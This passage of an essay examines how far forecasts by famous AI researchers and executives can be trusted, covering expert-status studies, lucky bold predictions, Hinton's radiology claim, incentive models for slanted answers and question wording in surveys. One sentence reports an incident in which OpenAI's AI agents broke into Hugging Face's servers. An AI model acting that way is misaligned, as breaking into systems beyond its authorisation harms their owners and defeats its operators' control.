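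Judging by Burgman and colleagues' data, high status probably goes with slightly better answers, but it is a poor way to pick one person to ask. They concluded, a little more strongly, that status can't identify the accurate people. But in a workshop of 20 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant, so only a strong link would have been significant in any one workshop. High-status people did better in nine of the 12 comparisons. Weighting the workshops by size and pooling them gives a positive correlation between status and accuracy of a little under 0.2 in both rounds, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.37.

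In every workshop but one, the group's average after discussion was about as good as the answers of its highest-status member, or better. This comparison somewhat favors the group, because it used the high-status person's answers from *before* the discussion. *Predicting Experimental Results*, which avoids that problem, had 208 academics forecast the effects of 15 treatments in an experiment. Their average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the results and was more accurate than 96% of the forecasters. A reporter who calls a single expert loses the benefit of averaging, however good the expert is.

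### People who called it

Some people become famous for one bold prediction that came true. The management scholars Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argued in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that such a success can be a sign of *poor* judgement.

Suppose a market crash has a 10% chance of happening each year, and nobody can tell which year it will be. Of 1,000 forecasters, 100 predict a crash every year, and the other 900 each predict one in a random 5% of years. When a crash comes, all of the first 100 have predicted it, along with about 45 of the others. The forecasters who always predict a crash are 10% of the total but about 69% of those who now look prescient.

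The 100 people who always predict a crash are wrong in 90% of years, while each of the other 900 is wrong in only 14%. On average, the 145 who called the crash will therefore be wrong about 66% of the time in future, compared with 14% for the 855 who missed it. Calling two crashes in a row is an even worse sign. Only two or three of the 900 would do so by luck, so about 98% of those who called both always predict a crash.

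Denrell and Fang found a similar pattern in the Wall Street Journal's surveys of economic forecasters. Denrell (2013) says in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* that the analyst with the most correct extreme forecasts (six) had the worst overall record. His forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others. Another forecaster, Sung Won Sohn, correctly predicted high inflation after visiting a company that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two previous periods he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

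A critic at Daily Speculations complained that the data covered only 2002 to 2005 and that the measure of bold success was peculiar. The first complaint is fair, since three years contain few real surprises and all the forecasters faced the same ones. The critic also thought the measure alone would produce the reported correlation of 0.53 between bold successes and average error. I doubt this, because a correct bold call usually reduces a forecaster's error for that period.

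Denrell goes too far, however, in saying that successful bold predictions don't signal competence at all. Suppose that 50 of the 900 occasional predictors are skilled enough to predict 80% of crashes without ever raising a false alarm. They are 5% of all forecasters but would be about 22% of those who predicted a given crash. Correctly predicting a crash therefore makes it more likely that a forecaster is skilled, but also more likely that the forecaster always predicts one. We can tell the two apart by their forecasts for years without a crash.

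Hinton's commitment to neural networks looks like a bold prediction that came true, but he also did much of the work that made it come true. That work took skill, so his success is good evidence of his judgement about research. It is weaker evidence of forecasting ability, because it is a single success and we rarely hear about researchers who were just as committed to ideas that failed.

### Famous predictions about AI

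Armstrong and colleagues re-examined several well-known predictions, starting with the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave the field its name. The conference's four organisers included Marvin Minsky and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. They proposed that ten people spend two months on problems such as getting machines to use language, form concepts and improve themselves, and they expected a significant advance on at least one. It would have been hard to find better-qualified people, and their plan was careful, but they badly underestimated the difficulty.

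The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had no background in AI when he attacked the field in a 1965 paper, *Alchemy and AI*. He correctly predicted that optimism about AI would fade and that ambiguity in language would be a serious obstacle. He also suggested that digital computers might be near their limits, which was wrong.

Which of these predictions looks better depends on when they are judged. In 2014, Armstrong and colleagues could write that nobody had completed the Dartmouth tasks, but computers now use language fluently. The organisers were wrong by decades about the timing but right that computers could do this. Nobody could have worked out from their credentials that Dreyfus would be the better guide to the 1970s and the organisers to the 2020s.

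Ray Kurzweil's record is easier to score because he made so many predictions. Armstrong and colleagues split the forecasts for 2009 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* into 172 statements. Nine volunteers assessed them in random order, counting a statement as true if it had come true by 2011. Of their 531 assessments, 42% were "true" or "weakly true", 46% were "false" or "weakly false", and the rest were "cannot decide". Armstrong and colleagues considered this impressive because many of the predictions were specific, though they had no other forecaster's score on the same statements to compare it with. Kurzweil scored himself 102 out of 108 in one review of his predictions and 127 out of 147 in another. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that his model of steady exponential progress in computing deserved more trust than his personal judgement, because he didn't seem to learn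 from his misses.

They also summarised 95 predictions, made between 1950 and 2012, of when human-level AI would arrive. Among dates up to 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts. Over a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, and the predictions that had already failed showed the same pattern. One group could still be more accurate, because its dates could be centred closer to the truth. But in the 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, citation counts were barely related to the dates researchers gave. If famous and obscure researchers give much the same dates, neither group can be much more accurate than the other.

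### The radiologists

Hinton made his most famous forecast at a conference in Toronto in 2016, when he said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than them within five years, or ten at most. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, and in May 2026 there were 7,469 open jobs. Young doctors who took Hinton's advice missed out on a well-paid profession that is short of staff.

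Not every shortage in radiology is evidence against Hinton's forecast, though. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) sets the forecast beside a shortage of 600 imaging technicians in the San Francisco Bay Area in its headline. But technicians operate the scanners, and Hinton was talking about the doctors who interpret the images.

In 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had meant only image analysis, and that he expected radiologists to work alongside AI. His prediction was closer to the truth for image analysis. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, describes systems that detect abnormalities, measure tumours and sometimes draft an interpretation. But Wu also stresses that radiologists must understand the task well enough to notice when the machine is wrong, so they can't leave the reading to AI.

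Hospitals might still have needed new radiologists even if AI had become better than radiologists at reading every scan. As Quiroz-Gutierrez explains, radiologists also advise other doctors, monitor patients and sometimes perform procedures. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read. Hinton's deep expertise in image recognition gave him no special knowledge of hospital work or insurance rules.

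Listeners easily miss this kind of gap because of the halo effect, the tendency to assume that someone who is very good at one thing is very good at others. Armstrong and colleagues suggest imagining that the same prediction came from someone else, such as Warren Buffett or the Archbishop of Canterbury. If it then seems less convincing, it was convincing partly because of who made it.

It would be unfair to judge Hinton as a forecaster by this prediction alone. People repeat it because it failed so clearly, and choosing it for that reason is as selective as choosing a memorable success.

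### Three laureates, two messages

Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. In November 2026 he warned that humanity might have been better off if nobody had developed AI (Αρσενίου, 2026, *Ίσως τελικά η ανθρωπότητα να ήταν καλύτερα χωρίς την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*). Bengio is also worried, and in May 2023 both men signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. LeCun didn't sign it, and the next month he told the BBC that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous".

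A television producer who wants a Turing Award winner to talk about AI risk can decide what the audience hears by choosing whom to call, because Hinton and Bengio think the danger is serious and LeCun does not. Suppose that winning the award made someone 70% likely to be right about this, and that the three had formed their opinions independently. A viewer who starts at 50% should then put the chance of serious danger at 30% after hearing only LeCun, or at 70% after hearing only Hinton. Hearing all three also leads to 70%, because LeCun's opinion cancels out one of the other two. If Hinton and Bengio had influenced each other so much that their opinions counted as one, hearing all three would leave the viewer at 50%.

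Famous researchers' reasons are more useful than their prizes for judging their views. For example, LeCun has long argued that today's language models are the wrong route to human-level AI, and a listener can weigh that argument against new evidence about what the models can do.

### What famous people may know

Tetlock, Burgman and Denrell studied other fields, and there are good reasons why AI might be different. A pundit on the Middle East mostly reads what other pundits read, but the head of an AI company sees results months before anyone outside does, works with some of the field's best researchers, and helps decide what the company will build next. Company leaders' forecasts for 2025 and 2026 were more accurate than those of most other groups. Older researchers have also seen several waves of excitement come and go, which gives them a longer view.

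I find the argument about unpublished results convincing for forecasts of the next year or two. It is much weaker for forecasts about 2050, or about how many radiologists hospitals will need, because no laboratory has unpublished results on those. Long experience in the field is also weak evidence of good judgement, since Hinton and LeCun lived through many of the same disappointments and still disagree.

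Someone with inside information and someone who is merely confident can sound the same to a listener. The New Yorker describes an experiment in which the psychologist Gary Wells staged a theft and then tested the eyewitnesses. Jurors found confident witnesses more persuasive, but confidence was almost useless for judging who was right.

Scoring forecasts could distinguish well-calibrated researchers from overconfident ones. Someone who says 90% and is right 90% of the time gets an average Brier score of 0.09. Someone who says 90% and is right 70% of the time gets 0.25, the same as a person who answers 50% to everything. It takes around 20 independent forecasts to distinguish these two people with reasonable confidence, and few famous researchers have published that many with clear probabilities and dates. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) recommends well-designed competitions for questions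 like this, which are otherwise very hard to answer. Famous and less famous researchers would need to answer the same questions before the outcomes were known, including questions where nothing dramatic is likely to happen.

Inside information should also help people at a laboratory most on questions about its own next models, and their advantage should shrink once the results are public. If they are just as sure about employment in 2040, where they have no such advantage, they are probably just confident, not better informed.

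## What experts gain or lose by answering in public

Even an expert with a carefully formed opinion has to decide what to tell a reporter. A startling forecast can attract investors or readers, a soothing one can please an employer, and a wrong one may have no consequences for the expert for decades. A small model helps work out how far such rewards should move an answer.

### A formula for slanted answers

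Suppose an expert believes that an event has probability *p* but publicly reports *r*. Misreporting costs the expert (*r* − *p*)², which is exactly how much it worsens the expected Brier score. The impression made on the audience is worth *b* × *r*, so a positive *b* rewards high numbers and a negative *b* rewards low ones. The expert chooses *r* to maximise

*br* − (*r* − *p*)²

The slope of this expression is *b* − 2(*r* − *p*), which is zero when

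*r* = *p* + *b*/2

With *b* = 0.4, an expert who believes 10% will say 30%. With *b* = −0.1, the same expert will say 5%.

Real speakers differ in how much they care about being wrong. If we multiply the penalty by a weight *k*, the shift becomes *b*/(2*k*). The table shows what someone who believes 10% would say.

| Weight on the penalty (*k*) | Reward for high numbers (*b* = 0.4) | Reward for low numbers (*b* = −0.1) |
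|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 7.5% |
| 1 | 30% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 90% | 0% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

When experts face no penalty for being wrong, even a tiny reward pushes their answers to an extreme. A forecast about 2050 carries almost no penalty, because the speaker may have retired before anyone can check it.

The shift doesn't depend on *p*, so changes in a person's public estimate can be more informative than the estimate itself. If it rises from 30% to 40% while the incentives stay the same, the private estimate has also risen by ten points. This inference fails at the ends of the scale. With *b* = 0.4 and *k* = 1, everyone who believes 80% or more says 100%, so a listener can't tell them apart.

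Averaging experts' answers doesn't remove a slant or a mistake that they share. The average answer is off by half the average *b*. A listener who knew *b* could subtract the slant, but with any real expert the listener has to guess its size and often its sign.

### Herding and standing out

The reward in this formula depends only on what the expert says. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, analysed forecasters who don't care what listeners do with a forecast, but want to look talented when the outcome arrives. All of them share a common expectation, and each also has some private evidence. An honest forecast is a weighted average of the two, and the weight on the private evidence is

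*w* = τ / (τ + ν)

where τ is the precision of the private evidence (one divided by its variance) and ν is the precision of the shared expectation.

Suppose the shared expectation for human-level AI is 2050, one researcher's own evidence points to 2030, and both deserve equal weight. The honest forecast is 2040. An audience that trusts the researcher will infer from this forecast that the evidence pointed to 2030, and will later judge the researcher's talent by how close 2030 was to the truth. But the researcher thinks the truth is most likely around 2040, and so would rather appear to have evidence pointing to 2040. Someone with that evidence would honestly forecast 2045, so the researcher says 2045. In general, the weight on private evidence falls from *w* to *w*², and forecasts bunch around the shared expectation, which economists call herding.

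Biasing a forecast only works on a trusting audience. Listeners who expect the bias will correct for it, which gives forecasters a reason to change their answers again. Ottaviani and Sørensen proved that there is no stable outcome in which forecasts reveal all the private evidence, so forecasts become vague instead of biased. In the simplest stable outcome, forecasters reveal only whether their evidence points earlier or later than everyone expects. If the shared expectation has a standard deviation of 20 years, a sensible listener should take "earlier" to mean about 2039 and "later" to mean about 2061. That listener can't tell evidence for 2049 from evidence for 2020, because forecasters report both as "earlier".

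A contest with one prize for the closest forecast has the opposite effect. Most rivals' forecasts crowd around 2050, and anyone who is exactly right there has to share the prize with many others. Moving a little further from the crowd than 2040 hardly reduces the researcher's chance of being right, because the probability curve is flat at its peak, but it noticeably reduces the number of people to share with. When everyone reasons like this, the weight on private evidence rises to

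(√(τ² + 4ντ) − τ) / 2ν

With equal precisions, that is 0.62 instead of 0.5, and the researcher says 2038.

Exaggeration of this kind can improve a group's average. Suppose the true date is 2030 and the errors in many forecasters' private evidence are independent. Their average would be 2040 if they were honest, 2045 if they herded and 2038 if they competed. Each exaggerated forecast is less accurate on average than an honest one, but averaging cancels the private errors, and the exaggeration leaves less of the mistaken shared expectation in the result. AI researchers' errors are surely not independent, so the benefit would be smaller for them.

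Researchers distinguish herding from exaggeration by checking which way forecasts miss. Forecasts above the consensus tend to be too high if forecasters exaggerate and too low if they herd. Ottaviani and Sørensen reviewed studies of this kind and concluded that analysts who predict company earnings clearly exaggerate. Critics had objected that older tests looked stronger than they were because forecasters share many errors, but the newer studies corrected for this. Owen Lamont found that older forecasters stray further from the consensus than younger ones. One explanation is that people who have learned how good they are exaggerate to show it, which would apply to many famous researchers.

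The herding theory has some experimental support. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani studied what people report when evaluators check the reports against the truth and judge how well informed the reporter was. As the theory implies, people told the truth more often when the outcome was more uncertain, since a weak shared expectation gives them less to herd toward. But the experiment also produced two patterns that standard theory doesn't predict.

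Getting quoted about AI is a lot like the contest, except that experts get attention before anyone knows whose forecast was closest. Reporters can't wait until 2050 to find out, so they quote whoever sounds most interesting now. Ottaviani and Sørensen mention an earlier theory in which the audience never sees the outcome, and forecasters exaggerate in that theory too. Exaggeration therefore seems more likely than herding when experts forecast distant dates. However, the evidence comes from economic forecasters, whose predictions are usually tested within months.

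### Company leaders

Real speakers usually also care what the audience does next, so *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) combines reputation, contests and outright bias in one model. How the bias works depends heavily on the speaker's job.

The head of an AI company can use a bold forecast to raise money and to recruit researchers who want to be where the important work happens. The same forecast may also persuade a government to regulate the company. Talking about danger can frighten customers, but it can also suggest that the product is extraordinarily powerful.

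Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shows how hard it is to tell which incentive is stronger. In June 2026, days after filing confidentially to go public, it published a blog post suggesting that the world might benefit from slower AI development, provided that its peers around the world agreed and the deal could be enforced. According to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026), critics had long accused the company of "doom marketing", promoting its products by making them sound dangerously good. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the whole industry to slow down.

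In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who specialises in close readings of AI companies' publications, complains first that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and tried to sound as much as possible like a normal company. If these warnings were mainly a sales pitch to investors, we would expect the loudest ones in this document, which was written for investors. Mowshowitz is very worried about AI himself and may be quick to find a warning too weak. Still, the contrast suggests that Anthropic had a reason to sound alarming to one audience and reassuring to another, so no single value of *b* describes it.

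### Employees

Employees of AI companies know a lot about unreleased systems and usually have to keep it confidential. Their main risk in speaking publicly is losing their job, which can happen even if what they say is accurate. This risk mainly stops them from giving an estimate, rather than changing the estimate they give.

In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, a spokesperson says the company dismissed them because an investigation had confirmed that they handled sensitive information outside established procedures and broke the trust their work required. OpenAI denied that the firings were about "safety concerns or speaking out", but it didn't explain exactly what the three had done.

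The fired researchers give a different account in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate an incident in which its AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to make sure AI systems can still be monitored. According to the three researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

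Both sides have reputations to protect, and outsiders can't decide between their accounts without seeing what the three researchers shared and which rules covered it. But the effect on other employees depends on what they think happened. Even if OpenAI is right, a colleague who isn't sure what the rules allow may decide to say nothing to outsiders. The three researchers wrote that they feared OpenAI's comments about their dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement.

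The missing statements could bias the public's picture either way. The public hears too little worry if worried employees stay quiet while contented ones give interviews, but it may hear too much if worried employees resign and then speak, because contented employees have no reason to leave in protest. Geoffrey Hinton said he left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. His explanation is some evidence of what he felt unable to do as an employee, but not of how many of his colleagues agreed with him.

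### Academics

University researchers are usually freer to speak, but they need funding and their colleagues' respect. The threats to both have changed over the years.

In the 1960s, critics of AI could be shunned. Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic, later recalled that AI researchers at MIT didn't dare to be seen having lunch with him. Later, it became risky to make bold claims about AI. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a report for Britain's Science Research Council that criticised AI for failing to deliver what its researchers had promised, and most British universities lost their support for AI research. At the field's low point, according to a 2005 New York Times article, some computer scientists avoided the term "artificial intelligence" for fear of looking like dreamers.

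An academic may therefore have a positive *b* in one decade and a negative one in the next, which makes changes in what academics say harder to interpret. If professors begin to give earlier dates for human-level AI, they may have seen new evidence, or they may just have stopped worrying that such dates will embarrass them. Both can happen at once, because good results make bold forecasts more respectable.

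### Public advocates

People who have spent years arguing for a position have an extra reason not to move. Suppose that an advocate once announced a probability of *r*₀ and dislikes contradicting it, so that the total penalty is (*r* − *p*)² + *c*(*r* − *r*₀)². The best report is then

*r* = (*p* + *cr*₀) / (1 + *c*)

If consistency matters as much as accuracy (*c* = 1), an expert who once said 10% and now believes 50% will say 30%. The answer always shifts toward the old statement, so it overstates the optimism of former optimists and the scepticism of former sceptics.

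Ray Kurzweil may have kept his 2029 forecast out of stubbornness, but an honest forecaster might also keep his date when other experts' dates are moving toward it. Kurzweil's generous grading of his own predictions is better evidence that he wants to look consistent.

In 2023 Hinton told the New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, or even longer, and that he no longer thought so. He also said that part of him regretted his life's work, which few scientists would say lightly. But a dramatic conversion attracts attention, and an advocate who has run out of new things to say might gain from one. Hinton's change of mind deserves extra weight mainly because he had so much invested in the view he was moving away from.

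### What it costs to be wrong

The weight *k* depends on where people speak as well as who they are. In an interview it is usually close to zero, especially for a forecast with no date. A company that sells shares to the public takes a bigger risk, because investors can sue over a material misstatement or omission in its registration statement. American law protects many forecasts by listed companies from such lawsuits, but not those made in an initial public offering.

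Regulators don't check that everything in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is true. The company had to state on the cover that the Securities and Exchange Commission had not judged the document's accuracy or adequacy, and that claiming otherwise is a crime. Because of the threat of lawsuits, leaving out a risk is more dangerous than listing one that never happens. Lawyers therefore list nearly everything, and a warning that something "may" occur tells readers very little.

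A change in the wording can tell them more. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI speeding up AI research, and the company can meet it by observing or expecting a doubling in the pace of progress, with AI plausibly responsible for much of the increase. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared what Anthropic told investors about this in three successive versions of its filing:

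- On 26 October it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards.
- On 2 November it added that this had already happened in the past, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold.
- On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not because of what it had observed in current ones.

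The admission that Anthropic had missed an earlier acceleration is the easiest of these to believe. It is unflattering, it concerns something that has already happened, and people inside the company could contradict it. The announcement of 10 November is harder to judge. It could worry regulators but also please investors, since Mowshowitz describes AI that improves AI as the company's core business plan. It appears in a document with legal force, but that only makes a statement more reliable if somebody could eventually show it was false. That would be difficult here because, as Zinner points out, Anthropic didn't specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when.

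Elon Musk's posts about his company's Grok models show the same pattern within a single channel, one that takes little effort to use. He was fairly modest about models that users could soon test and much bolder about one that they couldn't. In August 2026 he celebrated Grok 4.6 taking first place on a coding test, by 70.8% to 70.5% according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 tops CursorBench at $2.81 per task, far below rivals* (2026). IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026) reports that in September he put Grok 4.7 level with Anthropic's Opus 5.0 but not with 5.1, and admitted that its handling of images and other media needed fixing. He also suggested that Grok 5 might surpass everything then available, and when someone asked how close Grok 4.8 was to AGI, he replied that Grok 5 would be AGI.

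On 10 November he went further and described the unreleased Grok 4.8 as "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). This is an admission against interest, a statement that hurts the person who makes it. Such admissions are stronger evidence than boasts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Musk would boast about 90% of the models that beat their rival and 60% of those that don't. A reader who initially gave a model a 50% chance of beating its rival should raise that only to 60% after hearing a boast. Suppose also that he would admit defeat for 30% of the worse models but only 2% of the better ones. After an admission, the same reader should be about 94% sure that the rival is better.

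The real figure may be lower, because Musk had little to lose by the admission. Testers would have found out soon after the release anyway, and lowering expectations early can make a launch look better. He also predicted that Grok 5 could overtake Opus 5.5 within months, and readers may be more willing to believe this after hearing him be frank. The admission is good evidence about Grok 4.8 but almost none about Grok 5, which he still had strong reason to praise.

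### Taking the names off

Anonymity removes most of the reward for making an impression, which shrinks *b*, but it also removes the embarrassment of being wrong, which shrinks *k*. The slant depends on the ratio of the two, so anonymity doesn't necessarily reduce it. An anonymous expert has less reason to exaggerate but also less reason to think hard. Paying experts by a proper scoring rule can restore some of the penalty for being wrong, at least on questions whose answers will eventually be known.

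Economists have collected anonymous forecasts since the Livingston Survey of 1946. The surveys withheld names so that forecasters would give their best estimates without fear of being blamed for mistakes. But Ottaviani and Sørensen report that when Tom Stark examined the anonymous Survey of Professional Forecasters in 1997, he found signs of much the same incentives as in surveys that print names. A likely reason is that professional forecasters give the survey the same numbers they already sell to clients, so withholding their names does little to change their incentives.

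The same problem would affect famous AI researchers, whose views are often on record, more than obscure ones. Of Martin Ford's 18 forecasters, the two he could name gave the earliest and latest dates. If willingness to be named were unrelated to the answer, the chance of this would be 1 in 153. This result fits the idea that publicity attracts people with extreme views, but both men already had well-known public positions, and nobody knows whether the other 16 would have changed their dates if Ford had insisted on names.

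An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would ask a large group of AI experts for forecasts and tell a random half, before they answered, that their names would appear beside their forecasts. If the named forecasts were closer together than the others, that would suggest herding. A wider spread would suggest exaggeration, and a shift in the average would show a shared slant. The researchers would also have to count how many people in each half refused, because publicity can change who answers as well as what they say.

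### Why a motive doesn't make a claim false

Suppose a chief executive benefits from announcing that AGI is near and would do so whether or not it was true. The announcement is then equally likely in both cases, so someone who thought there was a 30% chance that AGI was near should still think so after hearing it. Lowering the estimate to 10% would make sense only if the executive were *more* likely to make the announcement when it was false.

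Motives can also result from beliefs. A person convinced that AI will transform the economy has a good reason to start an AI company or buy shares in one, and will then have a financial interest in saying what they already believed. We can't tell from that interest whether the belief came from good evidence. Sceptics have interests too, such as a rival research programme or a reputation for seeing through hype, so a reader who discounts only one side's statements will get a slanted picture.

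Evidence is more useful when it doesn't depend on the speaker's honesty. Anthropic had an obvious commercial motive to tell investors that its research was accelerating, but METR had spent about 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and METR's view that help from AI explained much of the increase. These findings make the company's claim considerably more believable.

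The check was only partly independent. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's reading of data they can't see. METR also has its own interests. It takes no payment from AI companies for its work, but they give it access to their systems and free use of their models, and a company that disliked its conclusions could stop cooperating.

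METR nevertheless contradicted its host, Anthropic, whose August risk report had put the acceleration below the factor of two that the company's threshold requires. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but calls it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that, by METR's calculation, the figures in the private version of Anthropic's report implied a factor of 1.97, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned toward thinking that the company had not yet crossed the threshold.

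## How an unstructured interview shapes the answer

An expert's answer can be misleading in print even when the expert has nothing to gain from it. In an unstructured interview, the expert and the reporter don't have to agree on what a question means, and the reporter decides afterwards which words to keep. Geoffrey Hinton's interview with the American broadcaster CBS in March 2023, shortly before he left Google, lost information at almost every step.

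### From the conversation to the headline

The interviewer asked whether Hinton shared the concern that a system much smarter than people would be massively dangerous because nobody knows what it would do. "I do a bit," he replied, and then talked about politics and what Vladimir Putin might do with autonomous weapons. A journalist collecting opinions could count this as a yes, even though Hinton's example was of a person misusing a machine that didn't need to be smarter than people.

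The interviewer then asked Hinton for the chance of AI "just wiping out humanity" and said he could laugh the question off. According to the transcript in *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*, Hinton put it somewhere between "naught percent and 100 percent", laughed, and said it was "not inconceivable". News articles repeated that last phrase, often without the rest.

The question had no date, so Hinton could have been thinking of the next ten years or the next thousand. It also didn't specify whether "wiping out" meant killing everyone or ending civilisation, or whether to assume that governments would try to prevent it. Because he had permission to laugh, he could answer with a joke. The phrase that is still quoted only rules out a chance of zero, so it fits 0.1% as well as 60%. When it is quoted without the joke that came before it, his refusal to give a number looks like a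 considered warning.

If the interviewer had followed up by asking whether the chance was above one in a hundred, and then above one in ten, Hinton might have given a usable range. But a follow-up like "So is it fifty-fifty?" can suggest a number the expert didn't have in mind, and readers rarely see which numbers came from the interviewer.

Prepared statements can be just as vague. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, who saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI irreversibly "in the very near term". One reader may take this to mean a 2% chance within five years and another a 40% chance within one. The same problem arose in 1951, when a CIA estimate called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had overseen the estimate,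 asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Numbers remove this ambiguity but leave others. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic in September, when millions of people learned that AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far more. Two researchers who both say 10% may be thinking of different catastrophes, in different centuries.

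### Rewriting the question

"Are you worried about superintelligence?" is a typical interview question, and no future event could prove an answer wrong. Each row of this table changes one thing about the question.

| Change to the question | What it fixes |
|---|---|
| Replace "worried" with an event: will AI cause a catastrophe? | A person who gives disaster a 2% chance may be very worried, and one who gives it 20% may be calm. |
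| Define the event: an AI system acting against its operators' instructions causes at least 1,000 deaths | People no longer answer about different disasters, such as job losses or a dictator's drones. |
| Add a deadline: by 31 December 2035 | People who expect trouble soon no longer give the same answer as people who expect it eventually. |
| Request a probability from 0% to 100% | "Possible" and "likely" become different answers. |
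| Name a judge: an official inquiry that reports by the end of 2037 | Nobody can redefine the event after seeing what happened. |

The finished question is "What is the probability, from 0% to 100%, that by 31 December 2035 an AI system acting against its operators' instructions will have caused at least 1,000 deaths, according to an official inquiry that reports by the end of 2037?" This wording is too clumsy for a television interview, but two people who answer 3% and 30% disagree about the same event, and researchers can eventually use Brier scores to compare the accuracy of their forecasts.

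Without a probability scale, experts who agree on how likely a risk is can give different answers. When The Conversation asked five experts whether AI poses an existential risk, three said no. Someone who puts the risk at 5% could honestly say either yes or no. One person who had answered questions about existential risk complained to AI Impacts that the questions didn't distinguish a possible catastrophe from a likely one. This person had assumed they meant "likely" and often said no, although one of the arguments was about a 5% risk.

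The rewritten question is more precise, but it uses a smaller disaster as a stand-in for human extinction, because nobody would survive to score a forecast of extinction. Someone who fears that people will gradually hand over control to machines, without any sudden accident, could give the smaller disaster a low probability and still be very worried. Several precise questions cover this worry better than one, and some of them can be conditional.

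A pilot study in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) shows how adding a condition to a question can clarify the answer. To make the vague idea that AI might greatly speed up AI research more precise, forecasters estimated the probability that, within the next few years, the field would make as much progress in two years as it had in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who had top records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The superforecasters' median rose to 18% in a scenario where AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. So they largely doubted that AI would soon be that capable, but were much less sceptical about what would follow if it was.

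### How far wording moves an answer

Each person in an interview usually hears only one version of a question, so nobody can tell how much of the answer came from the wording. A survey can give different versions to random groups, which will hold nearly the same opinions on average, so a large difference between their answers must come from the question. According to the *FAQ* for ESPAI, AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers, the team kept every version because earlier rounds had shown that seemingly unimportant choices affected the answers.

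The most famous example comes from the 2023 survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked some respondents about HLMI, which covers every *task*, and others about full automation of labour, meaning that unaided machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation by 2116.

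An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Both definitions were also limited to what was feasible, so the gap can't be explained by employers taking decades to adopt the machines. A single odd sample can't explain it either, because the gap was 77 years in the 2016 survey and 104 years in the 2022 one.

Other differences between the two versions may have contributed. Grace and colleagues point out that only the HLMI version included the instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who got the other version had already predicted when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to go. Someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for all jobs.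 Interviewers create the same kind of effect when they start with examples.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites the 69-year gap as a warning about wording but misstates how Grace's team defined HLMI. It describes HLMI as the ability to do *most* professions as well as a *typical* human, which is the much less demanding definition from Müller and Bostrom's earlier survey. If Grace's team had used that definition, a long wait between the two milestones would not be surprising.

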